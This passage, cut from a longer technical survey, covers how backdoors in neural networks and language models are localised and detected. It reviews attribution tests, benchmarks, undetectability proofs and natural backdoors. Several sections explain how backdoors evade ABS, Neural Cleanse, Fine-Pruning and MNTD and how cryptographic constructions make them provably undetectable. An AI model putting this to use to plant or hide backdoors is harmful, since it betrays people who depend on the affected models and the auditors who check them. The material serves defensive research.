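| Cars classified as trucks (of 1,215) | 5 | 2 | 6 | 160 |

The poisoning added 33 errors in the first row, and replacing either set undoes 29 of them, or 88%. Replacing set A leaves the other confusions close to their level in the clean network. Replacing set B makes the network less likely to classify anything as a car, so it also mistakes fewer buses for cars and misclassifies 160 cars as trucks. The neurons in set B influence the general preference for "car", which is strong in any network trained mostly on cars. They are a poor explanation of the attack, even though replacing them reverses most of the errors it added.

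The right baseline for each row is the clean network's count, not zero. In this example, the clean network already mistakes four trucks for cars, so the attack can't explain those errors.

That standard is hard to establish in Dahme's real experiment. Dahme reports that the clean network classified "≈0%" of trucks as cars. If the poisoned networks misclassified 95.7% of trucks, overall accuracy should have fallen by up to 2.6 points, but it didn't change. Variation between training runs might have hidden the drop, as Dahme suggests, or the clean network may already have been bad at recognising trucks. Its accuracy of 87.6% is only about three points better than calling everything a car, and roughly 134 of the 182 training trucks kept their correct label, which should have been enough for a network that could recognise trucks well. Without the clean network's full confusion matrix, we can't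 tell how much of the 95.7% the changed labels caused.

Dahme's other experiment shows why the fit test should include the trigger. As well as changing the labels, Dahme added a small white square to each poisoned spectrogram, the image of the sound that the network receives, to plant a backdoor. But the network classified 94.87% of test trucks as cars both with the square and without it. An investigator who found the square in the training data might look for neurons that respond to it, and trigger-activated change would rank them highly, but those neurons could not explain the errors on trucks without a square.

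When a backdoor depends on its trigger, inputs that closely resemble successful attacks but don't cause the error are useful for testing an attribution. If a yellow square causes the error and a blue one doesn't, the suspected neurons, taken together, should respond differently to the two. If the attack affects only stop signs, the neurons' responses should also help explain why a yellow square on a yield sign has no effect.

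### Repetition

A result that holds only for the inputs used to find it may be a coincidence. According to the replicator, *Backdoor Attribution* tested its repairs on prompts already used in fine-tuning. On new prompts, removing heads worked slightly better, so in this case reusing the prompts had not exaggerated the effect.

The selected components should also stay much the same when the investigator repeats the selection on slightly different data. Cavus and colleagues tested this by selecting neurons with each of five random resamples of their training data. The average Jaccard index was between 0.45 and 0.69 on three sets of questions, below the 0.7 they suggest as a minimum. That threshold is strict for small sets. Two sets of ten must share nine neurons to reach it, and two sets of four must be identical.

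The selection is unstable because the method uses a penalty that favours as few neurons as possible. When several neurons have nearly the same activity, it tends to keep one and drop the others. Of the 22 neurons selected across the three sets of questions, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that was left out. With a different penalty that spreads weight over correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the original selection remained among the top-ranked neurons.

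The chosen neurons were still useful. A classifier based on eight of them had an AUC of 0.974 for detecting false answers to biomedical questions. An investigator could similarly find a neuron that reliably detects a trigger, even though several others would do just as well. That neuron would be evidence of a mechanism, but it would be wrong to claim that the backdoor is located in it.

Repeating the test on retrained models is harder unless they are fine-tuned copies of one base model. Without a shared base model, neurons can't be matched by position, so the investigator has to compare their other properties, such as how deep in the network they are, how many it takes to stop the attack and which inputs activate them.

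Retraining also provides a control that tests on a single model cannot. If the investigator has the training data and can remove the poison, they can train a second model on the clean data and run the same attribution procedure on it. If the procedure finds an equally convincing set of "backdoor neurons" in the clean model, it isn't detecting the attack. Retraining a LoRA adapter takes a few hours at most, but retraining a large model poisoned in pre-training is usually unaffordable.

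### Planted triggers as a known answer

All five tests check an attribution indirectly, because nobody knows in advance which components are responsible. Researchers would rather evaluate attribution methods on cases where they know the right answer, and planting a backdoor gives them such a case for attributions to input pixels. If a network classifies an image correctly without the trigger and wrongly with it, the trigger's pixels caused the change, and the researchers know where they put those pixels.

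Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, built a benchmark called BackX on this idea:

1. Train an image classifier with a backdoor and give it an image containing the trigger.
2. Use an attribution method to score every pixel for its contribution to the target class.
3. Replace the highest-scoring pixels with those of the same image without the trigger.
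4. Check how much of the trigger the method found, and whether the network gives the right answer again.

The benchmark measures the first part of step 4 by trigger recall:

$$\text{Trigger recall} = \frac{|S \cap S^*|}{|S^*|}$$

where $S$ is the set of highest-scoring pixels and $S^*$ is the set of trigger pixels. If a trigger covers nine pixels and six of them are among the method's top nine, the recall is 67%. Choosing pixels at random would give a recall equal to the share of the image chosen, which is under 1% for nine pixels of a 32 by 32 image.

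Yang and colleagues compared nine attribution methods, including plain gradients and integrated gradients, on three image datasets. Gradient-based methods tended to do best, while methods that integrate gradients along a path gave more consistent results across datasets. Both groups located the trigger better when they attributed the raw class score rather than the probability, which is consistent with the vanishing gradients in the invented sign networks. Surprisingly, more visible triggers were not easier to locate.

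All the methods were better at lowering the target class's score than at restoring the original class's score. Yang and colleagues therefore combine the two effects in one of their measures, so that a method can't do well just by disrupting the target class. The replication found a similar gap in language models, where a repair often stopped the planted sentence but didn't bring back good answers.

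BackX tests attributions to pixels, not to neurons. The researchers choose where the trigger goes in the image, but training determines which neurons process it. A method that marks the yellow square perfectly could still rank the hidden neurons badly. Even for pixels, the known answer is approximate, because a network might learn to respond to only one corner of the square. An accurate attribution would then have low recall.

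### Whether a successful edit confirms the location

Researchers often support an attribution by editing the model where the attribution points and showing that the behaviour changes. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested this reasoning on facts in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) took 652 facts that the model got right, such as the city where the Space Needle stands, and located each one with causal tracing, a kind of activation patching. They added noise to the subject's name, restored the original output of a few neighbouring feed-forward layers, and measured what share of the right answer's lost probability this recovered. This share, called the tracing effect, is calculated in the same way as Kulumba and colleagues' recovery figure, but with probabilities instead of score differences.

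For the Space Needle, the noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.5, the tracing effect would be 0.54.

They then used an editing method called ROME to replace the fact with a false one, trying nine layers. If facts are easiest to change where the model stores them, edits should work best in layers with a large tracing effect. In layer 6, the method's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

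Part of the reason may be that ROME almost always worked. Its average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation among the other layers for tracing to explain. Because the edit worked in nearly every layer, its success in one layer also doesn't show that the fact was stored there.

Hase and colleagues also tried other kinds of edit. Tracing best predicted an edit's success when the edit closely resembled the tracing experiment, with noise added to the subject and the correct answer as the target. Even then, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation in success than the choice of layer did.

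Later work suggests that the type of localisation matters. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the components that look up a fact from those that later extract it for the answer. It reports that causal tracing and a related method mostly selected the second kind, which made edits less robust. The distinction resembles the one between neurons A and B in the invented circuit. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) cautions that a map of the current model may also be a poor guide to where further training should change it. Its "future mechanistic" approach chose better places to update than several static methods.

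These studies concern facts and skills rather than backdoors, but the same reasoning applies. An investigator who stops a backdoor by retraining layer 10 has shown that changes there can override it. To support a claim that the backdoor is in layer 10, they should show that edits of the same size to other layers work less well.

### Models whose altered weights are known

The best test of a method for finding the weights an attack changed would use a model in which researchers had let training change only certain weights. The investigator would receive the finished model, name the altered weights and compare them with the record of which ones training could change. Researchers have run such tests for memorised text and private data, but nobody seems to have published one for a backdoor.

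Chang, Thomason and Jia ran an early version of this test in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (2023). They inserted new information into a small subset of a language model's weights and checked whether localisation methods could find those weights. They confined the changes to chosen neurons in each layer, so they knew which neurons the methods should find. According to *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025), the results show that the methods can find neurons that contribute to memorisation, but removing those neurons often disturbs other memorised text.

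*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for unlearning, which try to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. The paper explains that the known location of that knowledge has to come from training, because researchers who used one attribution method to define the location and then judged another method against it would learn only whether the two agree.

They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the details of 1,200 invented people, split into six groups. They calculated the weight changes for each group as usual, but applied them only to a randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights, with a different 5% for each group. Training on ordinary text could change any weight. They then tried to remove the details of three of the groups with several unlearning methods, and checked whether the methods mostly changed the 15% of weights assigned to those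 groups.

On the smaller model's memorised email addresses, the best existing method had an AUC of 0.515, barely better than chance. It still suppressed the addresses almost as well as an "oracle" method that was told which weights to change and had an AUC of 0.915. But after a little more training on other personal details, models repaired with the existing methods leaked more of the suppressed addresses than the model repaired with the oracle, although one existing method matched the oracle for phone and driving-licence numbers. A repair can therefore appear to remove information while missing the weights that store it.

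The near-chance result probably makes backdoors look harder to find than they are. Boglioni and colleagues randomly chose which 15% of the eligible weights the attack could change, so a neuron with 4,096 eligible weights would have about 614 that could change, as would its neighbours. No neuron was altered much more than any other, which makes the task almost impossible for a method that selects whole neurons. They also measured where unlearning methods made their changes, rather than how an attribution method ranked the weights.

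A backdoor version could avoid both problems. Researchers could let poisoned examples change only one layer or a few dozen neurons, train the rest of the model on clean data, and give the model to investigators who don't know where the backdoor is. Lamparth and Reuel came close when they froze single modules in GPT-2 during poisoned fine-tuning, but the backdoor could still form in any of the other modules. Direct edits such as BadEdit would be an even simpler source of test cases, since the attacker chooses which matrices to rewrite.

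Such a test would need careful scoring. In the circuit with neurons A and B, the training record would list only A, so an investigator who named B would be marked wrong even though B carries the attack.

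## Attacks that neuron-level inspection misses

A model can pass an inspection of its neurons and still contain a backdoor. Each method looks for a particular sign, such as a single neuron that can change the answer by itself, and misses attacks without it. Researchers have measured these failures on models they poisoned themselves. Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of network, no practical inspection of the weights can reveal a backdoor.

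### A trigger with two parts

ABS assumes that a single neuron can change the model's answer. Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, tested ABS on a CIFAR-10 classifier with a backdoor that worked only when an image contained both a yellow triangle and a red square. The attack success rate was 99.9%, and ABS didn't detect the backdoor. Fine-Pruning left the success rate at 99.62%. Neural Cleanse left it at 99.82%, even though Veldanda and Garg gave it the target class.

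They published no scores for ABS. The released ABS program could run on only one of their nine backdoored models, so they couldn't check whether it would have caught a simpler backdoor in the same setup.

Veldanda and Garg attribute the failure to a backdoor that needs several neurons at once, like the joint pair in the invented sign networks. This is plausible, but a trigger with two parts doesn't always produce such a pair. Suppose neuron A detects the triangle, neuron B detects the square, and a later neuron computes $C = \max(0, A + B - 1)$. C outputs 1 only when both shapes are present, and raising C alone could change the answer. ABS may have failed because the network had no neuron like C, or because its trigger search never found a pattern that activated one. The published results don't distinguish these explanations.

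### The same trigger with different training settings

In 2018, Fine-Pruning completely removed a face-recognition backdoor triggered by sunglasses. But when Veldanda and Garg trained a model with a sunglasses trigger under different settings, Fine-Pruning reduced the attack success rate only from 99.98% to 95.97%. In their model, clean images also activated the backdoor neurons.

An attacker could get this result without knowing about Fine-Pruning, since settings such as the learning rate vary between projects. But Veldanda and Garg searched for settings that made their attacks effective, so their results show that such failures happen but not how often.

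Another of their models had three triggers, each with its own target class. Fine-Pruning cut the success rate of the sunglasses trigger from 100% to 0%, but lipstick still worked on 52% of images and coloured eyebrows on 82%. An investigator who knew only about the sunglasses would have concluded the repair was complete.

### Backdoors spread over many neurons

*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) tested ABS on the kind of attack it was designed for, a small patch that makes the model assign every image to one class. The released ABS code reports a backdoor if a trigger it reconstructs works on more than 88% of images. With either 11% or 1.5% of the training images poisoned, the real trigger worked over 99% of the time, but the reconstructed triggers stayed below the threshold, so ABS did not report a backdoor.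 They worked about as often as triggers reconstructed from clean models.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that heavy poisoning concentrates a backdoor in a few neurons, while lighter poisoning scatters it across the network. They didn't count the neurons, so this remains a hypothesis. Their result also conflicts with the much better results in the original tests of ABS. Those tests included poisoning rates of 1%, 9% and 50%, but Qiu and colleagues point out that the ABS paper gave a single score for all three rates, which may have been the best of the three.

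In another experiment, they poisoned half the training images, a rate at which they expected ABS to work, but kept the backdoored models' weights very close to those of clean models. The table gives the success rates of the real trigger and the best trigger ABS reconstructed.

| Network and data | Real trigger | ABS trigger, clean model | ABS trigger, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 99.8% | 21.2% | 21.8% |
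| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 99.8% | 57.7% | 56.0% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 99.8% | 8.6% | 9.6% |
| VGG-16, traffic signs | 99.9% | 32.7% | 31.2% |

A lower threshold wouldn't help, because the clean model scored higher than the backdoored one in both VGG-16 rows. Architecture affected the score far more than the backdoor did.

In 2025, researchers reported that a backdoor can spread so widely that pruning the neurons most responsive to the trigger also lowers accuracy on clean inputs. An attribution can then be accurate but of little use for repair, because the neurons it identifies are also used in normal processing, as some of Gaperon's language heads are.

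### Blind spots in the test itself

Sometimes a detector reports no backdoor because of how it calculates its score. Neural Cleanse reconstructs the smallest trigger it can find for each class and checks whether one is unusually small. If $t$ is the list of trigger sizes, its anomaly index is

$$AI = \frac{|\min(t) - \mathrm{med}(t)|}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{med}\big(|t - \mathrm{med}(t)|\big)}$$

where "med" is the median. An index above 2 indicates a backdoor. Qiu and colleagues proved that a model with two classes can never reach 2. Suppose the triggers for the two classes cover 5 and 500 pixels. The median is 252.5, both sizes are 247.5 away from it, and the index is $1/1.4826 = 0.67$. Any other pair of unequal sizes gives the same result. Neural Cleanse would therefore pass every malware detector that sorts programs into "safe" and "malicious", whether or not it had a backdoor.

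It also had trouble with deep networks. Across four architectures and two datasets, it distinguished the clean model from the backdoored one in only one of eight cases. It flagged both models in two cases and neither in the other five.

Detectors trained on example models may learn to respond to differences unrelated to the attack. MNTD, which classifies models by their outputs on selected inputs, had an AUC of only 0.43 on a set of VGG-11 networks all trained for 50 passes through the data. When Qiu and colleagues trained the clean networks for 100 passes and left the backdoored ones at 50, the AUC fell to 0.13, so the detector usually ranked clean models as more suspicious. It had evidently learned to respond to the length of training. A classifier that uses weights instead of outputs could make the same mistake if its clean and poisoned examples differ in such a way.

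### Backdoors that work only some of the time

A backdoor with a low attack success rate is harder to trace because removing the neurons behind it changes fewer outcomes. If removal halves the success rate, an investigator who tests separate samples of prompts before and after needs about 11 prompts per sample for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result when the original rate is 100%, but about 430 when it is 10%. At 1.4%, the rate in Hu and colleagues' run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the number is about 3,300. Testing the same prompts before and after removal requires fewer, but still many more for a weak backdoor than for a strong one.

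Detection scores often exclude weak backdoors. To qualify for one of TrojAI's language-model rounds, a poisoned model had to have a success rate above 95% for every trigger. Reese and colleagues also studied 40 models trained for that round regardless of whether they qualified. For each layer, they averaged the activations $x$ at the last token over prompts that set off the backdoor, did the same for all other prompts, and used the difference as a probe:

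$$s(x) = x \cdot (\mu_{\text{active}} - \mu_{\text{other}})$$

A high $s$ indicates that the backdoor is active. The AUC at the best layer for each backdoor averaged 0.935. AUC correlated with the attack success rate (0.82), which suggests that weak backdoors are harder to detect.

But most of that relationship came from where the poisoned examples placed the attacker's response. In some models, the response came immediately after the trigger, and the average AUC was 0.998. In others, it could appear anywhere later in the text, and the average was 0.865. The correlation between AUC and attack success was 0.48 in the first group and −0.20 in the second. AUC may therefore depend more on how the backdoor behaves than on how often it works.

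The labels probably also made weak backdoors look harder to detect. A prompt with the trigger counted as "active" only if the model produced the attacker's response. With a weak backdoor, the probe had to predict which triggered prompts would succeed, which is harder than recognising the trigger.

Building these probes required knowing the trigger, but knowing the trigger isn't always enough to identify a feature for the backdoor. Reese and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on a question-answering model poisoned with the trigger word "playfully" and looked for features specific to that word. In several layers, triggered and ordinary text shared fewer features in the poisoned model than in a clean one. But harmless inputs also shared fewer features with one another in the poisoned model, so the researchers couldn't conclude that the autoencoders had learned a backdoor feature.

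### Undetectability as a game

These failures don't rule out a better method. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) ask whether any method could succeed. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it change the decision on any application by slightly altering its details.

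Their definition of white-box undetectability amounts to a game:

1. A referee tosses a coin. On heads, an honest trainer produces a model $h$. On tails, a malicious trainer produces a model $\tilde h$ and keeps a key.
2. The examiner receives the whole model, including every weight. The examiner also knows the training algorithm and the training data, but not the key.
3. The examiner guesses which trainer produced the model.

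If $A$ is the examiner's procedure and an output of 1 means "backdoored", the examiner's advantage is

$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1] - \Pr[A(h)=1]\big|$$

An examiner who guesses at random has an advantage of 0. With an advantage of 0.1, the best guess is right 55% of the time. The backdoor is white-box undetectable if every efficient examiner has a negligible advantage. An examiner is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, which sets the size of the problem. An advantage is negligible if it eventually shrinks faster than one divided by any power of $n$.

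The examiner only has to say whether the model has a backdoor, but any efficient method for locating backdoor neurons would also win the game if it found them more often in the malicious trainer's models than in the honest trainer's. A proof of white-box undetectability therefore rules out every such method, including future ones.

### What the 2022 paper proved

Goldwasser and colleagues proved white-box undetectability for two kinds of small network, each with one hidden layer. The main result concerns networks of the form

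$$h(x) = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^m w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

The weights $g_i$ and offsets $b_i$ are random numbers, and training adjusts only the output weights $w_i$. The malicious trainer uses the correct data and training algorithm but tampers with the random numbers. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on similar assumptions. The second result covers networks whose hidden units replace negative sums with zero, and assumes that it is hard to find a faint, sparse pattern in random data.

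The cosine network is also a difficult case for attribution. Adding the key to an input reverses the sign of every hidden unit's output, and so reverses the answer. If three units contribute 0.9, −0.5 and 0.3, the total is 0.7 without the key and −0.7 with it. Removing the first unit changes these totals to −0.2 and 0.2, so the key still reverses the answer. The same is true after removing any other set of units, as long as the remaining total isn't zero. The tampering affects the whole first layer, and no small group of neurons carries the backdoor.

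Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a weaker result that applies to every training procedure. A malicious trainer can use digital signatures to add a backdoor that no efficient examiner can detect by choosing inputs and looking at the outputs. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Someone who reads the weights may notice that something was added, but still can't find an input that triggers the backdoor.

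### Obfuscated networks and language models

Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to networks trained by any method, provided the trainer obfuscates the network before releasing it (*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, 2024). Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. A company might use it to protect trade secrets or private training data.

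Their proof assumes one-way functions and "indistinguishability obfuscation", a strong form of obfuscation in which no efficient algorithm can tell which of two programs with identical behaviour was obfuscated. They also describe a version for language models that hides the backdoor signal in ordinary-looking text.

The condition on the honest trainer seriously limits the theorem, which compares obfuscated backdoored models with obfuscated honest ones and so doesn't apply to the ordinary networks that people download and inspect. A buyer could also refuse an obfuscated model. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical", and Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) later judged them far from practical in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* because this kind of obfuscation is so inefficient.

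### Computational and statistical undetectability

The 2022 and 2024 results are about computational undetectability, which means that the evidence may be in the weights but takes too long to find. Similarly, a pseudorandom generator might stretch a random 128-bit seed into 256 bits that look random. Only $2^{128}$ of the $2^{256}$ possible strings can come from the generator, so an examiner with unlimited time could list them all and almost always tell whether a given string was generated or truly random. With realistic computing power, the examiner could do no better than guess.

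Statistical undetectability means that the two trainers produce nearly the same distribution of models, so even unlimited computing power is of little use. The measure is the total variation distance between the two distributions, with densities $p$ and $q$:

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(p,q) = \frac12 \int |p(z) - q(z)|\,dz$$

This distance equals the largest advantage that any examiner could have in the game.

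Bogdanov and colleagues bounded the statistical distance for deep feedforward networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ inputs to $m$ outputs, the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range. For these networks, the distance is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring a logarithmic factor.

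The examiner therefore keeps a small advantage from the sum of the squared first-layer weights. If $n$ is 10,000 and $m$ is 100, this sum averages 1,000,000 in an honest model and about 999,900 in a backdoored one, but its standard deviation across models is about 1,400. An examiner who used only this sum would be right about 51.4% of the time. The advantage shrinks as the compression increases, but too slowly to count as negligible under the 2022 definition. The newer result is weaker in that respect, but stronger in that it covers examiners with unlimited computing power.

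| Result | Networks covered | What the examiner can do | Assumptions for undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any | Efficient tests using inputs and outputs only | One-way functions |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | Two kinds with one hidden layer and random features | Efficient tests of all the weights | Hard lattice or sparse-pattern problems |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network that the trainer then obfuscates | Efficient tests of all the weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation |
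| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and two other conditions | Any test of all the weights | None |

The backdoor in the 2026 paper also has a different effect from one that changes the answer after a small alteration to the input. It lets the attacker make a large alteration, by adding a secret list of +1s and −1s to the input, while the output stays almost the same. An attacker could use this to make a system treat two different inputs as a match.

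Standard attribution scores would not reveal this backdoor even if the investigator knew the secret list. With 10,000 inputs, a random list of this kind typically changes each first-layer output by about 100. The secret list changes it by almost nothing, and the later layers also barely change, so trigger-activated change would be close to zero for every neuron. The suspicious sign is an unusually small response, but most methods are designed to find a large one.

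Honestly trained networks of this type almost always contain such lists too, but nobody can find them efficiently. An examiner with unlimited time could find one in either kind of model, so finding one wouldn't show that someone had planted it. The main difference is whether the trainer knows one, and the weights contain almost no evidence of that.

### How far the theorems reach

The theorems apply to a trainer who controls the random numbers or the final form of the network. Someone who slips a few hundred documents into a training set controls neither. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that poisoned data would probably fail their test for undetectability. They cite a 2018 detection method by Tran and colleagues, but Veldanda and Garg note that this method assumes the defender has the poisoned images, so an investigator who has only the model can't rely on it. Ordinary poisoning has not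 been proven undetectable, but no known method reliably finds it in every model.

The networks are also unusual, since most modern networks start from random weights and then train all their layers. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors would survive such training. Bogdanov and colleagues avoid the problem by never training the first layer. They cite two other recent constructions for more practical image classifiers, one with a proof of computational undetectability and one with only experimental evidence that it resists several defences.

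A backdoor can also be undetectable without giving the attacker much extra power. The undetectability proof for the 2022 cosine network still holds, but Bogdanov and colleagues point out that someone without the key can efficiently find alterations that work even better than the attacker's. In their own construction, under the usual lattice assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently come close to what someone with the key can do.

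Some undetectable backdoors can still be disabled. Goldwasser and colleagues show that averaging a model's outputs over many slightly noisy copies of an input can block any backdoor that is triggered by changes to the input much smaller than the noise. The defender doesn't have to find the backdoor, but needs a limit on the size of those changes, and too much noise makes the model less accurate. Further training is less dependable. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a malicious trainer can build a network that behaves normally but doesn't change at all under standard gradient training.

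### Knowing the trigger or holding a clean model

The examiner in the game has never seen an attack. In the cosine network, an investigator who has one altered input and its original can subtract one from the other to get the key, then add the key to other inputs and check whether the answers reverse. For the backdoor in the 2026 paper, the same subtraction gives the secret list, and comparing the model's outputs on two inputs confirms that the list works. Nobody could have found the list efficiently from the weights, so having it is strong evidence that someone planted it.

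The signature backdoor and the one for obfuscated networks reveal much less, because seeing altered inputs provably doesn't help anyone create new ones. An investigator could rerun the recorded attacks and compare activations on those inputs, but couldn't add the trigger to new images, which the usual calculation of trigger-activated change requires. Any attribution would therefore be limited to the attacks that someone happened to record.

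How much a clean model helps depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor. Subtracting the clean model's weights from those of Qiu and colleagues' poisoned models would reveal the slight changes, but wouldn't by itself show what they do. For the signature backdoor, comparing the networks themselves could reveal the parts the attacker added. Running both networks on the same inputs wouldn't help, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient search can find an input on which the original and the backdoored model disagree.

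The cosine network has no clean earlier version, because the tampering happens before training starts. But if the bank had supplied the random numbers itself, it could compare them with the first layer of the finished model. Training never changes that layer, so any difference would show that the numbers had been replaced.

Even the trained model from before obfuscation would probably not help an examiner inspect an obfuscated network. Indistinguishability obfuscation is supposed to hide which of two equivalent programs was obfuscated, even from an examiner who has both.

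## Why suspicious neurons do not prove poisoning

An inspection can also find a backdoor in a model that nobody attacked. The five tests of an attribution help establish that certain neurons cause certain errors, but neurons can cause errors for many reasons besides poisoning.

### Outliers that arise by chance

With its CIFAR-10 settings, Channel Lipschitz Pruning flags any channel that scores more than three standard deviations above the average for its layer. As an illustration, suppose a clean network has 5,000 channels whose scores are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The probability that a given score exceeds the mean by three standard deviations is 0.00135, so the expected number of flagged channels is

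$$5000 \times 0.00135 = 6.75$$

A clean network would have about seven suspicious-looking channels on average, and only about one clean network in 850 would have none. Raising the threshold to 4.26 standard deviations would mean that only 5% of clean networks had any flagged channels, but the method would also miss more real backdoor channels.

Real scores may not follow a bell curve, so it is safer to run the same procedure on several clean networks of the same kind and count the outliers. If clean networks typically have four to ten, finding seven in the suspect model is not evidence of poisoning.

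### Backdoors that nobody planted

Channels that stand out by chance may have no effect on the model's answer. Natural backdoors are harder to dismiss because a small pattern does change the model's output. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) shows one in a clean, publicly available classifier of everyday photographs. A 25-by-25-pixel patch resembling a junco's eye and beak, placed in the corner of the image, made the model classify 78% of hummingbirds as juncos, another small bird. Some neurons must respond to that patch, and removing them might well stop the error, but they learned to recognise juncos from correctly labelled photographs.

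In *Training with More Confidence* (2022), Wang, Ding and colleagues measured how well such patterns work. They trained four classifiers on clean data, then reconstructed triggers covering 2% to 12% of the image. They repeated the test on classifiers trained with NONE, their method meant to prevent backdoors. The table gives averages over six trigger sizes.

| Data and network | Natural ASR, ordinary training | Natural ASR, NONE | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, NONE |
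|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Network in Network | 87.62% | 34.21% | 91.02% | 86.94% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 71.88% | 37.49% | 90.78% | 81.83% |
| TrojAI, VGG-11 | 72.09% | 56.68% | 99.88% | 99.04% |
| TrojAI, ResNet-18 | 54.33% | 34.98% | 99.91% | 98.13% |

An investigator who saw an attack success rate of 88% could easily mistake a natural trigger for a planted backdoor. However, a patch that covers 12% of an image can contain much of a real object, so the averages probably overstate how well a small natural trigger works.

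Wang and colleagues explain both kinds of backdoor with the same geometry. A trigger sets some pixels to fixed values. If an image had only three pixels and the trigger set the last one to 0.9, every triggered image would have the form $(x_1, x_2, 0.9)$, so all of them would lie on one plane. A network with a perfectly reliable backdoor assigns that whole plane to the target class. They argue that this happens more easily when neurons behave linearly. For example, a neuron that replaces negative sums with zero behaves linearly if its sum is almost never negative.

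NONE therefore looks for neurons whose sum is at least zero on about 95% or more of the training inputs. It discards training images that produce unusual activations in those neurons, gives the neurons new random weights and continues training. Across the planted backdoors tested, this cut the average attack success rate from 93.34% to 1.91%. For natural backdoors, the average fell only from 71% to 41%.

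The geometry is the same whether the network learned to respond to the pattern from poisoned or clean data, so it can't be used to tell which kind of data produced a given neuron. NONE also flagged a few neurons as "compromised" when the training data was clean. Using it on clean data lowered accuracy by about two percentage points on average, and by more than five in the worst case.

### Separating planted triggers from natural features

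EX-RAY tries to distinguish natural backdoors from planted ones. A natural trigger should work through the same features that normally distinguish the two classes, as the beak does for juncos, while a planted trigger, such as a yellow square on a stop sign, should mostly work through other features.

The method starts with a trigger that another scanner, such as ABS, has reconstructed. It splits the network into $g$, the layers up to a chosen point, and $h$, the layers after it. For an image $x_V$ of the source class $V$ and an image $x_T$ of the target class $T$, it searches for the smallest mask $M$, with one number between 0 and 1 per channel, for which

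$$h\big(M \odot g(x_T) + (1-M)\odot g(x_V)\big) = T$$

$$h\big(M \odot g(x_V) + (1-M)\odot g(x_T)\big) = V$$

In words, copying the chosen channels from the target image into the source image must change the answer to $T$, and copying them the other way must change it to $V$. EX-RAY finds one mask, $M_1$, for ordinary images of the two classes, and another, $M_2$, for source images with and without the trigger. It calls the trigger natural if the masks overlap enough:

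$$\sum_k \min(M_{1,k},\, M_{2,k}) > \beta\, \min\Big(\sum_k M_{1,k},\ \sum_k M_{2,k}\Big)$$

Suppose channels 3, 5 and 8 distinguish stop signs from speed-limit signs. A trigger that works through channels 3, 5 and 9 shares two of the three, so with $\beta = 0.5$ EX-RAY would classify it as natural. A trigger that works through channels 1, 6 and 9 shares none and would be classified as planted. Because the search for masks is imperfect, EX-RAY also classifies a trigger as natural if each mask can replace the other on more than 80% of images.

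Liu and colleagues tested the method on thousands of TrojAI models. The table shows how many models ABS flagged with and without EX-RAY filtering its results.

| TrojAI round and trigger | Poisoned models flagged, ABS | With EX-RAY | Clean models flagged, ABS | With EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygon | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
| Round 2, photographic filter | 260 of 276 | 204 | 293 of 552 | 32 |
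| Round 3, polygon | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 |
| Round 3, photographic filter | 213 of 252 | 149 | 334 of 504 | 39 |
| Round 4, polygon | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 |
| Round 4, photographic filter | 331 of 361 | 242 | 376 of 504 | 46 |

For the round 2 polygons, EX-RAY cleared 199 of the 218 clean models that ABS had wrongly flagged, but it also cleared 56 poisoned ones. ABS raised so many false alarms partly because its search included large triggers. Including them was reasonable, since the planted polygons in that round covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. With the size limit at 3,200 pixels, ABS flagged over 400 of the 552 clean models, so the size of a trigger is a poor guide to whether someone planted it.

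They also tried to separate the triggers with ordinary neuron attribution, by comparing activations in the 10% of neurons that mattered most. With the attribution tool DeepLift, false alarms for the round 2 polygons fell to 11, fewer than with EX-RAY, but only 152 of the 276 poisoned models remained flagged. They explain this by saying that such tools find the neurons that matter for recognising a class, while EX-RAY searches for those that distinguish one class from another.

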